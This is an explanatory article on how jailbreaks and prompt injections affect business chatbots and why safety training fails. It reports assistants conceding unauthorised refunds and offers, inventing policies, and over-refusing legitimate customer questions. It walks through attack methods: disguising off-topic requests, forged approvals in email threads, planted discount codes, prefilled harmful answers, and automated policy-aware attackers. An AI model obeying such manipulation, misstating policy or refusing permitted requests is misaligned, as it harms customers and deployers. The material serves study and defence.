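# Jailbreak resistance of commercial AI assistants and the reliability of business products built on them

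## What is a jailbreak, and when does it make a product unreliable?

An AI assistant uses a large language model to answer people in ordinary language. The model has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. A few providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading models and sell access to them. Other companies, called deployers, buy that access and build products on it, such as support desks, booking agents and coding tools. Providers train their models to decline certain requests, deployers add their own rules, and some users try to get around both. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its training or safeguards should prevent.

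How much a jailbreak matters to a deployer depends on which rule the assistant broke and what the product can do.

### One message through a shop's assistant

Suppose an online kitchenware shop has an assistant on its support page and accepts returns for 30 days. On day 41, a customer writes that her kettle leaks and asks for a refund.

The shop's software puts other text in front of her message before sending it to the model. The system prompt comes first. It contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model, including what the assistant is for, which topics it should avoid, and when it may offer a refund. Customers normally never see it. The software may also add the returns policy and the customer's order record. The model receives all of this as one long text, with labels for where each part came from, and produces a continuation.

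That continuation may be a reply or a call to a tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, uses "tool" for a program that the assistant can call to perform a specific task. The shop might provide one tool that reads orders and another that issues refunds. The result of each call goes back into the conversation and the model runs again, until it produces a final answer. A refund tool moves money, so a mistake in using it costs more than a badly worded sentence.

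Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that screen requests or answers and can block them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that organises jailbreak research into one scheme, sort defences by whether they act on the incoming message, in the system prompt, in the model's training, while the answer is being produced, or on the finished answer. The provider controls the training and whatever happens inside the model, and may run its own classifiers. The shop controls the system prompt, the documents, the tools and any extra filter it buys or builds. Most shops are what Xu and colleagues call black-box defenders, which can work only on the model's inputs and outputs. Such a shop can remove the model's access to the refund tool, but it can't retrain the model to withstand a persuasive customer.

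OpenAI reserves "system" messages for itself and calls the deployer's instructions "developer" messages. Anthropic calls the deployer the "operator" and the deployer's instructions the "system prompt".

### The formal definition

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak with three ingredients: a harmful request H that the model M would normally refuse, a transformation T that turns the request into a different prompt, and a judge that looks at the result. The jailbreak succeeds when

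Judge( M(T(H)), H ) = true.

In a jailbreak, somebody takes a request, H, that the model would decline and rewrites it until the model responds, and a judge confirms that the response delivers what H was after. The judge compares the response with H rather than the rewritten version, because the rewriting may have hidden the original intent. If the model responds to the rewritten request but gives nothing useful towards H, it has not failed. The definition also assumes refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, because a model that answers H when asked directly has no refusal to bypass.

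Most tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the prohibited behaviour. Xu and colleagues object to relying on this number alone, partly because an attack can score well and still not work consistently. For example, a 10% rate could mean that one request in ten gets through every time and the other nine never do, so trying again gains the attacker nothing. It could also mean that every request gets through one time in ten, in which case an attacker who tries ten times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if the tries are independent. A universal jailbreak is worse than either, because one technique works for a whole class of prohibited behaviour and whoever finds it can reuse it for each new request.

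Xu and colleagues have safety policies in mind, but the same structure applies to a refund on day 41 if H is anything the shop's rules forbid. The judge then needs the returns policy and the order record to decide whether the customer got something she wasn't owed.

### Injected instructions and plain mistakes

In an indirect prompt injection, somebody places hostile instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a product review. The customer may then be the victim rather than the attacker. The Model Spec gives tool results and quoted text no authority by default. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, likewise want Claude models to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as commands. Both documents describe a goal of training, but the injected instructions still arrive in the same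 stream of text as the real ones. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, placed prompt injection first again in August 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low.

Writers disagree on the terms. In a 2024 taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST put jailbreaking under "direct prompt injection", meaning hostile instructions that the user types. Willison calls this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short commentary on the taxonomy. The term "direct prompt injection" also often appears in studies of customers who argue a support assistant out of its policy. Their attempts count as jailbreaks in the sense defined above, because they are prompting the model past a safeguard.

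An assistant can also make an ordinary error without being attacked. For example, a customer asks in good faith how long she has to return a kettle, and the assistant invents a 60-day window. The Model Spec separates these cases in its list of risks. It puts a model misled by a malicious website under "misaligned goals", factual and reasoning mistakes under "execution errors", and compliance with a dangerous request under "harmful instructions".

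Assistants also make mistakes often enough to matter when nobody is attacking them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of them a simulated customer-service desk called τ-bench. The study excluded adversarial attacks, yet incorrect charges and refunds were still the most frequent kind of violation for every model. In the shop's accounts, a refund paid on day 41 looks the same whether the customer talked the assistant into it, a planted instruction triggered it, or the assistant got the policy wrong. The shop has to read the conversation to find the cause, and if it doesn't, it may spend money on the wrong fix.

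### The provider's prohibitions and the shop's rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly prohibit the model from contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, or from breaking the law. They apply in every product built on the model, whatever instructions the deployer writes. In one Model Spec example, a developer sets up a library assistant to output any book in full, but the model should still decline out of respect for the author's rights.

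Within those limits, the deployer has wide discretion over what the assistant does. The same document describes a shop assistant that should steer customers towards the shop's own products, a recipe app that should turn away a question about sports news, and a car-sales assistant that should refuse to sell a car for one dollar. Askell and Carlsmith compare the deployer to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency. The agency's code of conduct comes first, but within it the worker follows the owner's reasonable instructions, even when the owner gives no reasons. For example, if an airline tells the assistant not to discuss the weather, the model should assume there is a business reason.

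So a model can obey all of its provider's prohibitions and still break the deployer's rules, as it did with the one-dollar car. That sale endangers no one, and a classifier that screens for weapons instructions would find nothing in the conversation to flag. The two kinds of failure overlap, because OpenAI also makes obedience to the order of authority a hard rule, and by that standard the model that sells the car has failed its provider as well. But OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, in part because training can never cover every situation. OpenAI checks compliance with 596 prompts spread over 225 points of the Spec, fewer than three per point, and no public test set could contain every shop's returns policy.

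*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measured how often customers can get an assistant to break deployers' rules of this sort. The benchmark has ten customer-service settings and 100 scripted messages in which customers seek concessions they aren't entitled to. Two language models scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how much it conceded, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as success for the customer. After adjustment for the setting and the scorer, the success rate ranged from 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. It varied more between settings than between models, from about 56% in airline support to between 13% and 17% on a shopping hotline and around 2% in a second-hand marketplace.

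The exact figures deserve little weight. Each setting had only about ten scripts, so the airline result may depend heavily on their wording. The two scoring models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the five tested. Zhang recorded only the first reply, from assistants without tools, so the rates measure promises rather than actual payments. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. Still, assistants broke ordinary commercial rules in conversations that had nothing to do with weapons or any other prohibited subject.

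In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) at IBM built an automated attacker that takes the company's own policy into account when it argues with a customer-service agent. This worked better than well-known general-purpose jailbreaks. A model's resistance to those jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that it will keep to a particular shop's refund policy.

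### Reliability as four counts

Rabanser and colleagues borrow their idea of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A business that also has to cope with attackers and outages can measure reliability by correct task completion, adherence to its rules, availability, and consistent behaviour across versions. A successful jailbreak or an excessive defence can damage each of these.

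Correct completion means that the customer's request has the right outcome. τ-bench scores this by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that company policy is binding in this test, so any departure from it is an error. A refund obtained by jailbreak leaves the database in the wrong state, and so does a false refusal, in which the model or a classifier rejects a legitimate request. For example, a filter for questions about toxic gas might block a customer's message asking whether the descaler she bought is safe to use near bleach. The shop would then fail to give her an answer she needs, even though no attacker is involved.

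A measure of how well an assistant follows rules should account for the severity of violations as well as their frequency. A customer who gets the assistant to write a limerick about a rival shop has jailbroken it but done almost no harm, while one who extracts somebody else's address has done a lot. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a low-severity violation weighs 0.25 and a high-severity one weighs 1. If 2% of conversations break a rule, with an average severity of 0.5, the score is 0.99. Because the score can be this high when one conversation in fifty has gone wrong, they keep it out of their overall average. An overly cautious assistant can also break rules, because a shop's rules include duties such as giving out safety notices or passing a complaint to a person.

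Availability is the share of legitimate requests that the product is able to serve. Jailbreaks can reduce it, because a shop that discovers a series of refunds obtained through them may switch the assistant off while it investigates. A defence can also reduce availability when there is no attack, by blocking honest customers or triggering a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a different and usually less capable model. Askell and Carlsmith treat the risk of too much caution as no less real than the risk of harm.

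A consistent assistant succeeds each time it repeats the same task. An assistant that handles a task correctly 90% of the time will get five out of five independent runs right only 59% of the time. τ-bench's pass^k measure accounts for this by requiring success in all k trials. Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of new models, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster.

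A new model version can also change how a product behaves. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company began rolling out a new model in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, and revised the Model Spec on August 18. A deployer faces similar changes whenever it moves to a newer model, which is not always more resistant. In Zhang's test, the scripted customers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.5% against its successor, GPT-5, so a shop that upgraded would have more than doubled its exposure to those scripts. A stricter version can instead make the product refuse legitimate questions. Even if the shop hasn't changed its code, the descaler question that got a useful answer in June may be refused in August.

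## How does a jailbreak change what a deployed product does?

A jailbreak changes the text that a model produces. This causes losses when software acts on that text, for instance by paying a refund or sending an email, or when a person relies on it. The same jailbreak might embarrass a company if its assistant can only write replies, but expose a customer's private records if the assistant can look them up.

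In some of the recorded cases, members of the public got a live product to misbehave. In others, security researchers attacked a product with its owner's permission, or built a copy and attacked that. The public's attempts have mostly led to jokes and small financial costs. Nearly all the alarming outcomes come from the researchers' attacks. Because researchers publish their successes, their work is good evidence that these outcomes are possible but a poor guide to how often they occur.

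### Off-topic answers

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, began experimenting with its chatbot after it failed to give him useful information about a delivery. The bot swore and wrote a poem about how bad DPD was, and the company then switched off the AI component. ACS's *When AI chatbots go bad* uses his case to illustrate the reputational risk that companies run when customers play with their support bots. DPD lost only some reputation and, for a time, part of its support channel.

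Companies try to prevent this by telling the model what to talk about. *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers"; Brejlová, November 2026) describes how Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher at the internet company Cloudflare, got round such an instruction in front of an audience in Prague. He used a comics website's chatbot that was supposed to recommend comics and keep to subjects that might lead to a sale. It refused when he openly asked for help with programming, but wrote the program when he made the request look like part of choosing a comic. Alonso says such rewording works fairly often, depending on the model and the skill of the person asking.

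Alonso also showed that an attacker can turn such a chat window into a service for other users, which may concern a website's owner more than one off-topic program would. He used the altered assistant to get a cookie recipe, a short science-fiction story and more code, all of which the website would pay for.

### Paid computing for strangers

Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A company that puts an assistant on a public page therefore pays for the public's use of it, and some people have taken advantage of this to use the assistant for their own purposes at the company's expense.

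The best-known target is Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) reports that developers discovered in March 2026 that Pepper would write Python code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat page communicated with Chipotle's servers. Another, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to an open-source coding program and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed its product so that the connection no longer worked.

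Two months earlier, a Chipotle spokeswoman had said that the viral post about Pepper was "Photoshopped" and that the bot neither used generative AI nor could write code, according to CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026). Her statement is hard to reconcile with Wright's account of a working tool and a hurried repair, although the repair doesn't prove that the first screenshot was genuine. CIO.com did reproduce the misuse of Amazon's customer-service bot, after users had posted examples of it writing code and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

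How much this costs is a matter of dispute. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO.com that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000, or roughly ten times as much. Suppose that 5% of a shop's conversations are of the expensive kind. Their share of the bill is

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 34%,

and the whole bill is 45% higher than it would be if every conversation were ordinary. This fits the estimate of another analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, that 5% to 8% of traffic could consume a quarter or more of the spending.

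A third of the bill can still be a small amount of money. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs two cents, and 10,000 such answers cost $200. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner doubts that the practice will do much damage, because most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group wonders why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replies that free versions quickly cut off people who ask complex questions, while company chatbots often have no limit. These are experts' opinions rather than measurements of losses.

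In the Chipotle case, the law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz told Wright that the activity didn't meaningfully affect the company's costs. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, compared it to taking too many free samples of cheese. The developer may have run the greater risk, because he had published instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots. Lev-Aritz thinks this could help establish intent in a lawsuit.

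### Unauthorised offers and broken policies

OpenAI's example of a car-sales assistant that should refuse to sell a car for one dollar has a real precedent. In 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealership's website got its ChatGPT-powered chatbot to offer cars at very low prices. The Decoder blamed a bot that would respond to anything and that nobody had properly configured or tested. The chat was offline by the time The Decoder reported the story. The carmaker called the episode "a good reminder of the importance of human intelligence" in a statement that appeared in The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support*.

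If a jailbroken chatbot offers a customer a car, the dealership loses the car only if it honours the offer or a court enforces it. A jailbroken assistant with a refund tool can lose the company money directly, by issuing refunds itself.

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, tested customer-service agents that had tools of this kind. In a bug bounty, a business pays outsiders to report security flaws. He presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that he earned more than $50,000 from it in a few weekends.

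In one example, an AI agent grants a $4,200 refund because the email thread appears to contain a colleague's approval. The attacker wrote the approval himself, and the support software displayed it as a message from staff. The company's policy may well have allowed a refund with approval, in which case the model followed the policy but got the facts wrong. In another example, the attacker posts a comment about a nonexistent discount code on a company's public forum. The software that gathers the assistant's reference material copies the comment along with the company's real documents, and the assistant later quotes the code to customers who ask about discounts.

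In the refund example, the company loses the money. With the invented code, the company can either honour it and lose the amount of the discount, or refuse it, so that a customer who did nothing wrong faces a higher price than the assistant promised. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire name no customer who lost money in either way.

### Confidential data

An assistant can reveal only what somebody has given it access to. This may still be a lot, since a support agent needs to see orders to be of much use.

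Microsoft published an example of how the consulting firm McKinsey used Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, for customer service. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a replica of McKinsey's agent and connected it to a test account at Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. They presented an attack on the replica at DEF CON in 2025. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* later reported that the attack made the replica output complete records. McKinsey lost nothing because neither the agent nor the account belonged to it.

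The researchers' summary, *Pwn the Enterprise*, suggests that the result still mattered because they had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. They received an $8,000 bounty and list the problem as fixed, but they mean only that the particular injection they used no longer works. Other injections might still work.

Live products have leaked information too, though with less at stake. Akdag's *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration* describes an attacker who used only a browser, without logging in, to obtain a working support chatbot's complete system prompt and descriptions of its internal tools and infrastructure. The owner had authorised the test through a bug bounty. A returns policy in a system prompt is hardly a secret, but later attackers can use a list of tools to decide what to try.

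De Ceukelaire obtained account data in a way that barely involved the model. Some of the agents he tested accept requests by email and look up whichever account matches the sender's address. If the software doesn't check the sender properly, an attacker can pose as a customer and get that customer's account data. The real customer might ask the same question, so training the model to refuse suspicious requests doesn't help. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) draws the same lesson for small businesses, that a chatbot immune to hostile instructions can still be misused if nobody verifies who is requesting an action. The customer whose records leak is harmed first, and the company then faces any complaints and penalties.

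### Misused tools

Many chatbots can email a customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire found one that he could get to send a phishing email to a person of his choice from the company's real support address. The model wrote the text, and the surrounding software supplied the email account and failed to check who was asking. The victim of such an attack may never have spoken to the chatbot.

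Assistants for employees have a related weakness. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month of authorised attacks on two working assistants in Slack, a workplace chat program. One helped with IT and security and the other with software development. Both could reach systems such as email, code storage and internal documents, and they acted with the broad permissions of their own service accounts rather than those of the person making the request. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because a person can persuade it to do things that the program is allowed to do but the person isn't. The extent to which narrower permissions would help depends on the product's design rather than on the model.

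### When the chatbot errs without an attack

The most widely cited loss from a company chatbot involved no jailbreak. On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date, even after the journey. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, correctly stated on another page of the website, excluded requests made after travel.

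In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a small claim over a chatbot's statement as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what a chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

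Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36, and by the tribunal's calculation should have paid C$979.48. The difference, C$650.88, came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling does not settle how careful a company has to be. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had not said what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the bot may not have been a language model, though PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* presents the case under the heading of AI hallucinations. The type of chatbot did not affect the outcome, because Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

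PYMNTS pairs the case with one from April 2025, in which a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, told a developer that each subscription worked on only one device. The bot had invented the policy, and again no attack was involved. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before a co-founder corrected it.

### What other courts have decided

A German court considered the question of control in more detail. In April 2025 the chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty clinic, falsely told a user that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sued. The company argued that the bot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its training material contained no such claim.

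The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the consumer organisation in May 2026, treating the bot's answers as the company's own conduct. After the first complaint, Aesthetify had switched the bot off, added an instruction about questions on specialist titles, and installed a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The false statements then stopped. The court reasoned that a company that could fix the bot so easily had enough control over it to be held responsible for it. Each further violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

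Later that month a Munich court, in LG München I (2026), held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated summaries. The court treated the summaries as the operator's own content rather than as search results. The product was not a customer-service bot, but the court's reasoning was similar.

The law firm DLA Piper's review, *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), found no comparable American decision as of June 2026. The firm reads the Canadian and Hamm rulings as possible signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. The Canadian ruling doesn't quite support this, since it was based on a lack of reasonable care. A company that could produce records of testing might do better than Air Canada, which produced none. No reported South African case has yet dealt with a chatbot,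 but in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) expect that the company that deployed the chatbot would probably be liable.

Customers who act on a chatbot's suggestion don't automatically win compensation. In March 2026, the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid rejected a customer's claim for €8,159.66 against the bank Bunq (Kifid, 2026). She had followed a chatbot's suggestion to move money into a savings account and then couldn't withdraw it freely for more than two months. The chat record showed that, straight after the suggestion, the bot had told her she had two withdrawals left that month. The advice was not shown to be wrong, so the bank owed her nothing.

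None of these decisions concerned a user who had attacked the chatbot. The Canadian reasoning suggests that such a user's claim might fail, because a claimant must have reasonably relied on the chatbot's statement. Someone who had manipulated a dealership's bot into offering a car at a very low price would struggle to show that. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it still lets them present evidence about the other side's share of the fault.

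An innocent customer has a stronger claim than the attacker. If an assistant quotes a discount code that a stranger planted on the company's forum, a customer who relies on it is in much the same position as Moffatt. A jailbreak therefore probably weakens the attacker's claim against the deployer but does little to protect the deployer from claims by other people.

### Does a model that refuses dangerous requests keep company rules?

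A model that resists jailbreaks does not reliably enforce a shop's own rules. Unlike the provider's prohibitions, these rules differ from one product to the next, and nothing in a polite request for a refund on day 41 shows that it breaks them. The model has to find the returns policy, compare it with the order record, and stick to the result while the customer argues.

Nakash and colleagues built their automated attacker, a system of several agents called CRAFT, around this difficulty. The system picks out the parts of the company's policy that bear on the customer's request, then one agent plans how to get round them and another conducts the conversation, adapting to the replies. The strategies often rest on false premises that mislead the assistant about the situation. CRAFT also leaves out anything that would alert the assistant to a breach of policy. Its requests therefore look ordinary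 even to a model that has learned to recognise hostile ones, which helps to explain why it did better than general-purpose jailbreaks.

*OffTopicEval* (2025) tests a simpler rule, that an assistant should stick to its subject. It defines operational safety as the ability to accept requests that fall within the assistant's purpose and refuse those that don't, and contrasts this with earlier alignment work, which had mostly focused on filtering harmful content. The benchmark covers several languages and several kinds of assistant. Every model, including the strongest, fell far short of reliable. Two remedies substantially improved the refusal of off-topic requests without retraining. Both use the prompt to direct the model back to the user's question or to the deployer's instructions. This suggests that some of the failure comes from how the model uses its instructions, which a deployer can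 influence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weaker evidence about current ones, though Alonso's comics bot failed in the same way in 2026.

A real product has to follow several policies at once. COMPASS, a benchmark by Choi and colleagues (2026), tests rules about what a particular organisation allows and denies. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) points out that such benchmarks usually build each question from one policy, and introduces COPAL, a benchmark in which several policies apply to the same request. For example, a customer might ask in one message whether the guarantee covers her kettle and how much compensation another customer received for his. The assistant should answer the first question and decline the second. Refusing the whole message would leave her without an answer about her guarantee, and answering all of it would disclose the other customer's compensation.

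Ideally, a deployer would test its assistant against its own rulebook. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, propose a set of measures that can be applied to any published policy. One score measures how well the assistant meets its obligations, giving more weight to serious ones. Another measures the share of that compliance that remains as adversarial pressure increases. If the kitchenware shop's assistant scores 0.90 with ordinary customers and 0.63 with manipulative ones, it has kept 70% of its compliance, and a test with only ordinary customers would have missed the drop. The measures also cover whether the assistant still follows a rule when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning, and whether it refuses too much.

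None of these experiments shows that refusing dangerous requests and keeping company rules are unrelated. A model that is generally better at following instructions might do well at both, and the models in Zhang's test did differ in how often they gave in to the scripted customers. Finding out would require scoring the same models on both and checking whether the scores are correlated.

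## How does safety training resist adversarial prompts, and why does it fail?

Before safety training, a language model has little tendency to refuse anything. It has learned to continue text, and a helpful answer is a natural continuation of a harmful question. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two open models that had not had safety training. Meta's Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6% of the time and Google's Gemma-7B 85.4%. The rates for the companies' safety-trained versions were 0% and 2.1%. Safety training therefore works well on undisguised harmful requests, and an attacker has to find a form of the request that the training doesn't cover.

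### How a model learns to refuse

Providers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. The model learns from example conversations in which a harmful request gets a refusal and an ordinary request gets an answer. For a request x and an example answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here p is the probability the model gives to the example's next token, given the request and the answer so far. The loss is high when p is low, so reducing the loss makes the model imitate the example.

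In the next stage, preference training, the model writes its own answers and learns from judgements about them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

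Finally, testers attack the model, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. The provider adds each successful attack to the training data, along with the response the model should have given.

Safety training improves the model's average behaviour on the prompts in its training data. An attacker doesn't draw prompts from that data, and needs only one that works. Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request in 9,999 of 10,000 phrasings. Its failure rate is 0.01%, but anyone who finds the remaining phrasing can use it every time and share it. The provider can then train against that phrasing, but doesn't learn how many others exist outside the 10,000.

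### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the first systematic account of why safety training fails, proposed two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because the same model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. If refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text in an improbable way, the model's training to be helpful may outweigh its training to refuse. In one test, Wei and colleagues replaced the part of an attack that created the conflict with a neutral greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

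The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because the data used for safety training is smaller and much less varied than the data used in a model's first training, which includes obscure formats and rare languages. The model can therefore understand some requests that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow requests in an unusual text encoding and often answered harmful ones that it would have refused in plain English.

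They tested attacks built on these two ideas against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The attacks still succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the two companies' red-teaming. The companies had trained their models against these 32 requests, but not in the forms the attacks used.

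The models are long obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the argument about scale has lasted better. Wei and colleagues expected that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because competing objectives come from what the training rewards, not from a lack of ability. A more capable model also understands more kinds of disguised request, so its safety training has more to cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

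### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues traced many jailbreaks to a shortcut in safety training, which can change only the opening words of an answer. They took models with no safety training, forced each answer to begin with a short refusal, and let the model write the rest. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had already learned from ordinary writing that a text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give the requested instructions. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its apparent success through this shortcut.

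The safety-trained models appeared to rely on this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the trained and raw versions' predictions at each position in a harmful answer and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

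Safety training fails partly because its two main stages give the model little practice in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals naturally decline at the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In preference training, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which often made it more resistant to several common attacks.

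This account also gives a concrete example of competing objectives. Once a model has started to comply, its tendency to continue the text plausibly makes it less likely to refuse partway through.

### What later research confirmed and revised

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination, and presents this as evidence for mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on both of the causes proposed in 2023, but describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

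Researchers have also found that shallow refusal depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training material in stages, measuring how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, the staged method produced about three times as much total suppression. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the ordinary one. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of an answer.

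*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) revises the explanation that refusal depends only on an answer's opening words. It found that as a model continues a harmful answer, its internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless content more and more clearly. This signal is hard to read from the words being generated, but it becomes clear when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. So the model has the information it needs to stop, but its training has not connected that information to what it writes.

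### Ranking instructions by their source

A model reads the provider's rules, the shop's rules and a customer's message as one text, so it needs a way to decide which prevails when they conflict. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow a fixed ranking called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI currently ranks system instructions first, followed by instructions from the developer (written by the deployer), the user and tools. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that jailbreaks, system prompt extraction and prompt injections can all count as failures to follow this ranking, which suggests that one kind of training might reduce all three.

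Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that satisfy the i-th source's instructions, in order of rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some answer satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the kitchenware shop, the developer's instructions rule out refunds after 30 days. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the assistant can follow both her request and those instructions, so it should write in French. If she demands a refund on day 41, it can't follow both, so it should refuse the refund.

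To train this behaviour, the OpenAI team wrote simple tasks that a short computer program could mark, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model without safeguards wrote messages to make the first model break the higher-ranking instruction. It tried each message on the current version of the first model and revised it based on the result. This automates red-teaming, and the attacks become harder to resist as the model improves. The team left requests for dangerous information out of the training because no simple program can mark the answers reliably, then checked whether the training carried over to them.

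With a safety policy in its system prompt, the retrained version of GPT-5-Mini behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Internal test of prompt injection | 44% | 100% |
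| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

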